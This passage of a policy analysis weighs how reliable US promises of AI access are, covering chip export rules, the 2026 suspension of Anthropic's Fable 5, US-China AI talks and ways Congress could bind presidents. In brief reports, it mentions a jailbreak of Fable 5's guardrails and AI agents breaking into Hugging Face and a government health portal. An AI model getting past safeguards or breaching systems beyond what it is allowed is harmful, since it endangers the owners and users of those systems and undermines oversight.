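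The offer lasted four months. BIS scrapped the rule 48 hours before it would have applied, according to Kharon, a company that tracks sanctions and export risks. O'Melveny (2025), an American law firm, reports that the bureau did so because companies complained that the limits suppressed innovation and kept them out of foreign markets, and because the rule was getting in the way of diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe.

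Many foreign governments welcomed this reversal. The rule had put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the middle tier, and two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, had objected on the day it appeared. They said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy American chips without limits. But any government that had started negotiating for a larger quota had wasted its effort, and Britain lost a privileged position that had not yet taken effect.

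The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS formally rescinded it, along with its control on model weights, in November 2026. Until then, foreign buyers had to rely on an announcement that BIS would not enforce the rule.

### What China may buy

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to stay within American limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip there, which stopped the trade. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200, with the government taking 25 per cent. The rules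 on the best chip China could buy had changed three times in eight months under one president.

Chinese officials had become wary of buying American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said the Chinese were trying to build their own chips and were probably many years behind.

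A rival that doubted American supply would act much like this, accepting worse chips now so that Washington could not cut it off later. But the low orders have other explanations. The H200 was an older design by then, Beijing wants its own chip makers to have customers, and Chinese firms could rent better American chips in other countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

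BIS restricted that arrangement on 16 November 2026. Its new rule requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide companies based in China, Macau or an embargoed country with more computing power than roughly 760 H200s (12 million units on BIS's measure of chip performance). A data centre that already serves such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, and chips that a foreign operator bought lawfully can come under the rule if it later takes on Chinese customers. The sole general exclusion is for systems that only recommend products or posts to users.

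The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk of diversion to China. All five were in the middle tier in January 2025 and were due to face a cap. The cap was dropped that May, but their companies must now apply for licences case by case. Data centres with American parent companies are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports, so an American cloud company can import chips into Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one.

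### Packages for friends

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies would offer foreign buyers complete packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications, and the best proposals could receive federal loans and guarantees. The order's stated purpose was to spread American technology and reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' AI. Buyers would instead depend on American companies and on whatever export rules Washington later applied to them.

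The largest sales went to the Gulf. When Trump visited in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres at least as large in the United States.

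Licences came more slowly than announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. That was about a third of G42's reported share for one year. Each later shipment needs its own authorisation, so the Emirates, like the rival in year five, has made much of its investment but has yet to receive part of the benefit.

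The United States and Britain signed the Technology Prosperity Deal during Trump's state visit in September 2025. The deal was a memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy that created no legally binding obligations. American companies announced large investments in British data centres at the same time. Three months later the *Financial Times* reported that Washington had suspended the deal because it was dissatisfied with Britain's progress on trade, including its tax on digital services and its food standards. The British government said it hoped to resume work soon.

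The United States thus used AI cooperation as leverage in a dispute about other things, as Dennis and colleagues had warned could happen, and it did so against Britain, one of its closest allies. The suspension had limited practical effect, because a memorandum does little by itself and the companies had made their own investment plans. It would have mattered much more if British ministries had depended on the deal for access to models.

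On 20 November 2026 Trump put this approach in doubt. He told reporters that he would not let American companies build data centres outside the United States and would penalise those that tried, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Four days earlier, BIS had published a rule that made it easier for American companies than for anyone else to run data centres in five foreign countries. A remark to the press does not change the regulations, but a government in the Gulf or in London that had planned around American data centres would have to decide whether to rely on the rule or the remark.

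### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic, a San Francisco developer, released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic provides only to selected organisations because it is good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 has extra guardrails. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, reports that on 10 June someone posted a jailbreak, a way around those guardrails, on the social network X. The government also said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, and CNN learned that the partner was Amazon.

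On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government cited national security authorities and told the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

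Formally, the department had imposed a licence requirement, and Anthropic could have applied for permission to serve foreigners. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, call it an export control imposed by private letter. BIS can tell a company directly that an item needs a licence, without publishing a rule or asking for comments, and it had stopped sales of the H20 the same way. American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the letter applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

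Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Customers of a cloud service share the same systems, and Stanciuc explains that sorting them by nationality was impractical. Other companies had also built Fable 5 into their software, so a request from an American firm might be on behalf of a user in Lagos or Seoul. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

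Anthropic complied but objected publicly. Gold's *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* reports that the company had watched a demonstration of the jailbreak, which found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic disagreed that a narrow flaw justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and said the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. The department did not immediately comment. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed only that the department had sent the letter.

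The order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to a law firm's briefing on the legal news site Mondaq (2026). It was unclear whether those controls can lawfully regulate access to a model that stays on the developer's computers, but no court had to decide because the order ended within three weeks.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a limited group of "trusted partners" among American government bodies and private firms. On 30 June he lifted the remaining restrictions. His letter stated that the company no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including to foreigners inside the United States, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Ghaffary and Eastland report that in return Anthropic pledged to deal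 actively with the models' security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Nobody had needed such approval three weeks earlier, since the president's recent executive order only asked developers to show the government certain new models before release. Neither side explained what Anthropic had changed (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*), so foreign customers could not tell what might bring the restriction back.

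Access to the stronger model, Mythos 5, returned more slowly for foreigners than for American organisations. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze* describes a plan to work with American officials to extend access to overseas partners through a programme that lets vetted organisations search their systems for flaws. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to partners that the administration had approved. The company said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default.

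Service was down for about nineteen days, so the rival would lose only about 0.5 on the earlier scale of 10 a year. The damage to its trust in Washington would be worse. The earlier cancellations all involved a dispute with the other party or an objection to the terms of the deal, but this time no foreign government had done anything. A rival that had kept every promise would have lost the models on the same evening as everyone else. Its access would then have depended on talks between Anthropic's executives and American officials, the only participants in Ghaffary and Eastland's account.

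The January 2025 rule had treated Britain differently from China, but the June letter put a British intelligence analyst and a Chinese student under the same order. A promise of favoured treatment would therefore have protected an ally only if it also covered emergencies that the American government declares on its own.

Anthropic's unusual position in Washington may limit what the episode reveals about other companies. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Anthropic was suing. No published evidence shows that the dispute caused the June order, which had a separate security reason. But a foreign government that chooses an American supplier is also exposed to that supplier's relations with whoever is in office.

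### A dialogue about accidents

The United States has been much more willing to talk to China about AI than to share it. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI risks. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but held no second round before Biden left office. In November 2024 the two leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi began AI talks again in Washington in September 2026. The White House then published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence." The White House said Xi had agreed to use the term, but China's own statement called the talks an AI dialogue (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree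 to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Berkowitz adds that nobody had defined which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

Such incidents had already happened. In July nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report such events to it. He said the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

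On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing methods were the only American AI expertise on offer. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out that his remarks left it unclear whether the incident channel was working yet.

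The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the public learned the results mainly from what each side said afterwards:

- Bessent said that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without one.
- Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, and gave no details or dates.
- The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries.
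- Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi had called for joint work to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

These statements are compatible, and the military understanding goes further than the one of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. The understandings are very loose political commitments, resting on a fact sheet, a television interview and two sets of remarks, so it would be hard to prove that either side had abandoned them.

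The dialogue does not give China models, chips, computing power or income. Trump has made clear, according to VOA, that he does not want to share the American lead, and in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve it. After Shenzhen, he said he wanted China to have only "older chips" and would accept it having none, but warned that it would then make its own. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He said China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

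So current American policy towards China includes nothing like the twelve-year offer, and McGuire's reason suggests that Beijing might refuse it anyway. The dialogue could survive a change of president better than a grander bargain, probably because it requires little of each side. Triolo thinks the incident channel could remain useful in periods of tension if both sides can protect sensitive information.

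### What foreign governments said and did

Official statements about dependence on American technology had become common well before the June suspension. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that Europe must not become a vassal of American or Chinese technology companies. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies so that they would not have "to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies). India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had announced in January 2025 that the country would use government-supported computing power to build its own foundation model, which other developers could adapt.

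All of these statements predate the order to Anthropic, so they are evidence of worries governments already had, not of their reaction to the news in June. The governments also had several motives for making them. Macron wants customers for French companies, and India wants models that work well in its many languages. Governments could have these aims even if American access were perfectly secure.

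Turning to China instead can be hard, as Malaysia's experience shows. In May 2025 its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that Malaysia would be the first country to use servers with Huawei's Ascend AI chips on a national scale. Her office withdrew the remark a day later without explanation. BIS had warned the week before that using those chips could break American export rules. Eighteen months later Malaysia was one of the five countries that needed licences for American chips.

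Beijing officially objected to the November rule, and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The ministry did not carry out the threat before the summit, and Xi gave Trump an unusually warm welcome, meeting him at the airport.

Commentators have drawn stronger conclusions than ministers have. During the June freeze, investors and technology executives warned that Washington was giving Chinese open-source models a chance to close the gap, IBTimes UK reports. Many of them had invested in American AI companies, and Fable 5 came back before customers had much time to switch. Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, said after Shenzhen that the summit would not change America's choice to compete with China and that his countrymen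 should not "harbour excessive illusions". Singh quotes an unnamed source at a leading Chinese laboratory whose colleagues worried that Washington might ban Chinese open models.

Governments that complained about dependence mostly kept buying. The Gulf states accepted American conditions for American chips, Britain wanted its memorandum back, and Europe's commissioners had asked for more chips. These governments seem to treat the risk of reversal as a reason to keep a second source of supply while taking what Washington offers. The rival in the AI bargain would not have that choice, because Washington is asking it to halt its own training programme, which is its second source.

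### Reversals without an election

The withdrawal of the tier rule was the only one of these changes that followed a change of president, so elections are just part of the risk. Within twenty months, one administration stopped and restored H20 sales, reportedly suspended the British deal, froze and released Anthropic's models, and then tightened the chip rules again.

The immediate causes had little in common. A trade dispute held up the British memorandum, and a jailbreak led to the June letter. The November rule came after the Commerce Department was criticized over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a related scandal. Megaspeed says it complies with American law. A rival could plan around presidential elections every four years, but it could hardly have predicted any of these events.

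Disagreement inside the administration made policy harder to predict. Lutnick favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent was more hawkish. The Commerce Department normally writes export rules, but it said the Treasury and the White House National Security Council had directed this one, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. A foreign government that had built relations with Lutnick's department would not have been dealing with the agencies that directed the rule.

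Some reversals helped foreign customers. H20 sales could resume after three months, and Fable 5 was available again in less than three weeks. In both cases, an American company with much to lose had pressed the government. Commercial interest may restore access faster than any diplomatic protest could. But Anthropic was fighting for its entire business, which had hundreds of millions of users and a planned stock-market listing. A supplier that stood to lose only one contract with a foreign rival would have less reason to fight, especially if the contract was unpopular at home.

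In Shenzhen, Trump offered Xi a different kind of assurance, that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things." Trump had two years left in office, while Xi has no fixed date for leaving. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping the spiral of export controls, which would give Beijing a reason to settle quickly. Still, both governments kept their commitments short. In November, Beijing renewed its suspension of an additional 24 per cent tariff on American goods for only two months.

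The midterm elections added pressure from Congress. William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, expected Democrats to press for stricter chip controls once the new Congress met in January 2027, and thought Beijing expected trouble. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told VOA that hearings and investigations could complicate policy but that the president's preferences would still carry great weight. The legislators most willing to bind a president on chips want him to sell fewer of them, so a rival that asked Congress to make an American promise permanent could instead get a law that prohibits keeping it.

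## Laws that make a promise harder to cancel

Congress could also pass a law in the rival's favour that forbids a president to end the AI bargain. The nearest precedents are two parts of the defence act for 2024. One bars presidents from taking the United States out of NATO on their own, and the other lets them sell nuclear-powered submarines to Australia. The rival would want to know what a hostile successor could still do under such laws in year five, and what would happen if he ignored them.

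### What a vote in Congress can add

Approving an agreement does not by itself stop a president from leaving it, so the rival should look at the conditions legislators attach. Hathaway reasons that since Congress may reject an agreement, it may also approve it on strict conditions. When both houses approve an agreement, the approving act is also an ordinary federal statute, which a president cannot repeal by leaving the agreement. Congress could therefore order the Commerce Department to license the rival's access to American models for twelve years. The order would have to apply even if the agreement ended, because a duty merely to carry out "the agreement" would then mean little.

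An AI deal made as a Senate treaty would probably need such a statute too. A treaty cannot appropriate money, so the House has a say in any treaty that costs something. In 1796 the House disputed that it had to fund a treaty with Britain that the Senate had approved, and it voted the money by only 51 to 48. The Senate now usually waits for Congress to pass the necessary law, or makes its consent depend on one. It consented to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste on that condition, but the United States has never ratified it. An AI treaty that needed a statute would require two thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty and majorities in both houses to pass the statute.

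Congress cannot make the commitment itself, even if it wants to. Hathaway thinks it would be improper for Congress to order a president to bind the country to an agreement, because only the president represents the country abroad. If Congress approved the AI bargain in a president's last weeks, his successor could decline to complete it, so the rival should keep its training runs going until the agreement is in force.

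### The law against leaving NATO

Under section 1250A of the defence act that the U.S. Congress passed in December 2023, the president may not "suspend, terminate, denounce, or withdraw" from the North Atlantic Treaty unless two thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes an act. The section began as an amendment by Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican, which the Senate adopted in July 2023 by 65 votes to 28, according to Marine Corps Times' *With eyes on Trump, Senate votes to make NATO withdrawal harder* (2023). The defence act passed by 87 to 13 in the Senate and 310 to 118 in the House, according to The Washington Times (2023).

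Other parts of section 1250A support the ban. No federal money may support a decision to leave, directly or indirectly. The president must consult the foreign affairs committees of both houses and notify them in writing at least 180 days before acting. The section also states that it does not imply the president may leave any other treaty without Congress. If a court strikes down one part, the rest survives.

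Section 1250A is the first statute to forbid a president to leave a treaty on his own, as Karen Sokol explains in the Congressional Research Service's *The North Atlantic Treaty* (2025). The earlier law on the Open Skies Treaty only required the president to wait before leaving. But the Justice Department argued in a 2020 opinion that Congress could not impose even that wait. A president who wanted to leave NATO could cite that opinion and tell his officials that section 1250A was void.

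Sokol expects a court to start from Justice Jackson's categories in the steel mills case, and thinks the outcome would be uncertain. Under those categories, a president who defied section 1250A would be in the weakest position and would win only if the power to leave treaties belonged to him alone. It counts against him that the Constitution makes joining a treaty a shared power and does not mention leaving one. In the nineteenth century the president and Congress often treated leaving as a shared power too, and no administration claimed until 2020 that the power was exclusively the president's. It counts in his favour that the Supreme Court has held that the president alone recognises foreign governments, although the Constitution does not mention that power either, and has struck down a statute that interfered with it.

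Judges may also be more willing to hear a case about a broken statute than they were to hear *Goldwater*, where Congress had passed no statute. An AI law could make a hearing more likely still by giving the American companies that supply the rival a right to sue.

Section 1250A has come close to a serious test once, on 1 April 2026, when Donald Trump, angry that allies had not helped reopen the Strait of Hormuz, said he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO. Many people expected him to announce it that night, but he did not, as James Lindsay recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). The law may have restrained him, but he also stayed in NATO after threatening the allies in his first term, when no such law existed. He insists he could leave despite the law, according to The Week's *Trump probably can’t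 quit NATO but he can wreck it*.

Some legislators do not seem to trust the ban either. In September 2026 Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, and Joe Wilson, a Republican, introduced the NATO Shield Act. Raufoglu (2026), in *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*, reports that the bill would end any withdrawal after thirty days unless Congress approved the withdrawal. NATO's treaty requires a year's notice, so the bill would cancel the notice about eleven months before it took effect. But a president who rejected the ban as unconstitutional would reject this bill for the same reason.

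### Staying in without delivering

A president can also make the alliance meaningless without violating section 1250A. The North Atlantic Treaty requires each member to answer an attack on another with "such action as it deems necessary", wording that American senators wanted in 1949 so that Congress could help decide the response. At the end of March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declined to say that the United States would defend its allies and left the matter to the president, according to The New Republic's *Trump Threatens to Leave NATO*.

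A president could also get round the ban by withdrawing troops. A separate law sets a minimum of 76,000 American troops in Europe, but the analyst Jennifer Kavanagh doubts that this minimum would withstand legal scrutiny, according to International Business Times UK's *NATO Fears Trump Could Turn Against European Allies if Republicans Lose Congress*. The article also reports that diplomats worry Trump will withdraw thousands of soldiers after a Pentagon review due to finish in December.

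A ban on leaving the AI bargain could be evaded in the same way. A successor could keep the rival connected but give it only last year's models, running slowly. Congress has one advantage over the senators of 1949, because computing service is easy to measure. The act could set a standard for models, hours and response times, and treat thirty days below it as a forbidden suspension, even if the president gave no formal notice.

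### Minimum terms, notice and survival

An agreement's own terms can also delay an exit. Besides requiring notice, an agreement can set a minimum term, which prevents parties from leaving for the first few years, or include a survival clause, which keeps some obligations in force for years after a party leaves.

| Agreement | How long it was to last | Notice to leave | What stays in force afterwards |
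|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Nothing |
| START I (1991) | Fifteen years, with five-year extensions | Six months | Nothing |
| New START (2010) | Ten years, with one extension of up to five | Three months | Nothing |
| Energy Charter Treaty (1994) | No limit, but no exit in the first five years | One year | Protection of existing investments for twenty years |
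| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | No limit | Twelve months, longer if the party is at war | Nothing |

The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships, is a good example of a treaty with a minimum term. Warren Harding's administration negotiated it, and the next three presidents, from both parties, kept it to the end. By December 1934, when Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty, its government's aims had changed much more than America's had, but it still had to wait two years for the treaty to lapse. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that several parties still broke the treaty in spirit or outright.

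The strongest survival clause in common use is in the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy and which the United States never joined. The clause protects existing investments for twenty years after a country leaves. Italy's exit took effect at the start of 2016. The following year Rockhopper, a British oil company, relied on the clause to begin an arbitration over Italy's refusal to let it develop an offshore field. In 2022 the tribunal awarded it €190 million. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators, but the case still shows a company using a treaty against a government that had already left it.

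The Energy Charter Treaty's survival clause has force because an investor can go to arbitration without any government's permission. EU governments, most of which have since left the treaty, have declared that the clause does not apply between EU investors and EU states. Several parties may thus try to escape a survival clause together, but in a two-party AI bargain Washington would need its rival's consent to do so.

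In the AI example, suppose a survival clause continued access for four years after a cancellation. The first eight years would be safe, and the last four would be lost only if the first successor cancelled. At h = 0.5, the clause would raise the offer's value from 70 to 100, slightly more than the 97.6 it is worth at h = 0.2 without the clause. If half of the presidents who cancelled also ignored the clause, the offer would be worth 85 at h = 0.5.

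The negotiators would also have to decide what the rival may do during those four years. If it had to keep its training runs stopped, it would fall further behind a country that had already left. If it could resume at once, Washington would supply a competitor and get nothing in return, which would tempt any president to ignore the clause. One compromise would let the rival resume training immediately while its access shrank by a quarter each year. If the successor honoured the clause, that would bring the offer's value to about 89 at h = 0.5.

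### Statutes and money that carry out the promise

A statute can also preserve a promise after the agreement behind it has ended. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979. The Congressional Research Service quotes the act's central promise, that the United States "will make available" the defence articles and services Taiwan needs to defend itself. Presidents of both parties have sold Taiwan weapons in the more than four decades since, though in practice the act lets them decide how much to sell and when.

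An AI law could be stricter than that. It could say that the Commerce Department "shall" license the named service to the rival, leaving officials no choice unless inspectors found a violation. If a later president's officials refused, the American supplier could ask a court to order them to issue the licence.

Presidents can be slow to carry out laws they dislike, even clearly written ones. In 2024 Congress banned the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Three days later Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he extended the delay several times that year. That delay benefited TikTok's users. A president who delayed the rival's licences would be withholding a benefit, so the supplier would have a much better case in court, but if the lawsuit took two years, the rival would still lose part of its twelve years.

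Congress usually appropriates money for one year, but it can let funds "remain available until expended". It used that phrase in 1976 even for a $50,000 meeting of NATO legislators. It could use the same phrase to fund several years of model access for the rival in one vote. A later president could then stop the spending only by withholding the money, which a 1974 law requires him to release unless Congress agrees within 45 days of continuous session to cancel it.

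Funding is easier to cancel when it has an expiry date. In August 2025 the administration proposed cancelling $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the budget year that much of it would lapse before the 45 days were over. In September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while a lawsuit continued. Money without an expiry date would have been harder to cancel this way, although the administration could still have spent it very slowly.

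### Submarines for Australia

AUKUS, a partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021, is the best recent example of a promise to share sensitive technology that is backed by a statute. The United States, which had shared submarine reactor technology only with Britain, agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Australia cancelled a large order for French submarines and later paid the French builder €555 million. Like the rival in the AI bargain, Australia gave up its alternative in return for a benefit that would arrive much later.

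Under the plan of March 2023, Australia would buy three American Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s, with an option on two more, and later build a new design with Britain. Selling a nuclear submarine needs authority from Congress, which the 2024 defence act gave. The act lets the president transfer up to three boats. At least 270 days before each transfer, he must certify to Congress that:

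- the sale will not degrade American undersea capabilities, and fits the country's foreign policy and security interests
- the United States is investing enough in building and maintaining submarines to meet its own needs as well as Australia's
- Australia has paid its share of the extra capacity and is able to operate the boats

The act says that the president "may" sell, so it permits the sale without requiring it. A president who disliked the deal could lawfully block the sale by declining to certify. He would have a defensible reason, since American yards have been building about 1.2 Virginia-class boats a year and would need to build about 2.3 a year to replace those sold. The first boat is due in about 2032, so the decision will fall to whoever wins the 2028 election.

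A second instrument, an agreement on naval nuclear propulsion, allows the three countries to exchange reactor information, equipment and material. They signed it in August 2024, and it took effect on 17 January 2025, three days before Joe Biden left office. It lasts until the end of 2075, but any party can leave on a year's notice. The fifty-year term therefore protects Australia from a president who might forget to renew a shorter agreement, but gives it only one year's protection from a president who wants to leave.

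After Trump returned to office, the Pentagon began a review of the partnership in June 2025 under Elbridge Colby, its policy chief, who had publicly doubted that the United States could spare the submarines. In October Trump told Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, that the project was going "full steam ahead". The Pentagon finished the review in December and said AUKUS would continue, but did not publish the findings.

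The law probably had little to do with this, since it did not require Trump to do anything. Australia had promised $3 billion to expand American shipyards and had paid about $1 billion by that October. It was also preparing a naval base near Perth for American submarines. Both gave Trump reasons to keep a promise he had not made. The law mainly helped by letting him proceed without asking Congress again.

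A law modelled on AUKUS would give an AI rival less protection. A requirement to certify that access does not weaken America's position would be easy to meet in the first year, when the two countries were closely matched. By year five, a president could refuse to certify this, arguing that any help to the rival reduced the American lead. An AI law should instead set conditions that the rival can meet by its own actions, above all keeping its training runs stopped.

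### Exit terms in proposed AI agreements

Researchers who draft international AI agreements have written much more about what to restrict than about how countries could leave them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) groups the proposals made since 2023 by their risk thresholds, rules, legal forms and supporting processes such as audits, and has no separate heading for exit. Finke observes that how an agreement weakens or ends has received little attention, although governments would care about it before signing.

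Finke considers an agreement among NATO members and China that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model. He recommends that it last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any party could leave earlier, but only because of extraordinary events and with four months' notice.

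Finke bases the four-month period on the risk that a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, and the members need time to stay ahead of that country. He notes that the period is short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and a co-author studied. If no outside country could catch up, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

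A change of government is a different danger, and four months' notice does little to guard against it. In the running example, the notice would raise the twelve-year offer by 2.5, to 72.5, at h = 0.5. The "extraordinary events" condition would hardly restrain a new president either. The ABM Treaty used the same phrase, and George W. Bush still withdrew from it.

The other conditions Finke discusses also concern the technology. He cites a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues that would relax the limits once experts agreed that methods for controlling superintelligent AI worked, misuse controls were strong and a monitored global project existed. A new president who thought the agreement was a mistake could reject all of these tests. Finke assumes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, but reputation does least to restrain a leader who won office by opposing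 the deal.

His five-year term helps more than his exit clause. If the parties signed at the start of a presidential term, only the fifth year could fall under a successor. At h = 0.5, the offer would be worth 45 out of 50, compared with 70 out of 120 for the twelve-year version. The parties would decide whether to extend about a year into the next term, when a new president would have his own officials in place. But the rival would have stopped for five years and would be behind when it negotiated the extension.

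### Should one Congress bind the next?

All these devices are open to a democratic objection. Voters who elect a president to end a bargain expect him to be able to end it, and a Congress that votes for an AI deal in 2027 has no better claim to rule in 2035 than the Congress elected in 2034. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted the general principle that one legislature cannot limit the powers of its successor.

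In that case, Georgia's legislature had sold a vast area of land in 1795 after speculators bribed its members, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. The Court nevertheless held that buyers who had acquired the land in good faith could keep it. A legislature can therefore change the law for the future but cannot always take back what an earlier law granted.

The ban on leaving NATO is mild by this standard. A later Congress can repeal it or approve an exit by ordinary legislation, so the president only has to win over the legislators whom voters chose at the same elections. In practice he would usually need sixty senators to end debate, but a majority can change that Senate rule. A twenty-year survival clause is harder to defend, since no vote at home can end the country's duty under it.

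In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs questioned whether legal barriers to repeal deserve special suspicion. Courts and scholars worry about laws that make a policy hard to repeal, but politicians get the same result by passing policies that strengthen their allies, weaken their opponents or change who takes part in politics. A pension scheme, for example, creates millions of pensioners who will punish anyone who cuts it. If people accept that as ordinary politics, it is odd to condemn a statute merely for requiring a vote before a promise is cancelled.

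Levinson and Sachs ask which obstacles to change are bad for democracy, but they do not show that binding a later Congress is harmless. Their reasoning could equally make people more suspicious of policies that build their own lobbies. For the AI bargain, it suggests that how the promise is protected matters less than which choices later voters still have. A law that let Congress end the deal by a simple majority after year four would leave voters in control, though service would have to continue while the rival rebuilt its programme. The case for such a review is strong because AI changes fast, and legislators in 2027 cannot know what it will mean to supply a rival with the best models of 2038.

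### What the law would have to achieve

By the earlier figures, if the rival would lose a further 60 from a cancellation, a statute that cut the reversal risk from 0.5 to 0.2 would raise the offer's value from 25 to 76. A rival that places a value of 50 on what it gives up by halting would then accept. To cut the risk that far, the law would have to stop three out of every five presidents who would otherwise have cancelled. Stopping one in three would be just enough for the rival to accept.

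That calculation ignores cancellations between elections, which seem to be common, judging by the recent record. The table below adds the 5 per cent risk used earlier to every year without a new term.

| Effect of the law | Risk at each change of term | Risk in each other year | Value of the offer | Value if cancellation costs the rival 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 5% | 60 | 9 |
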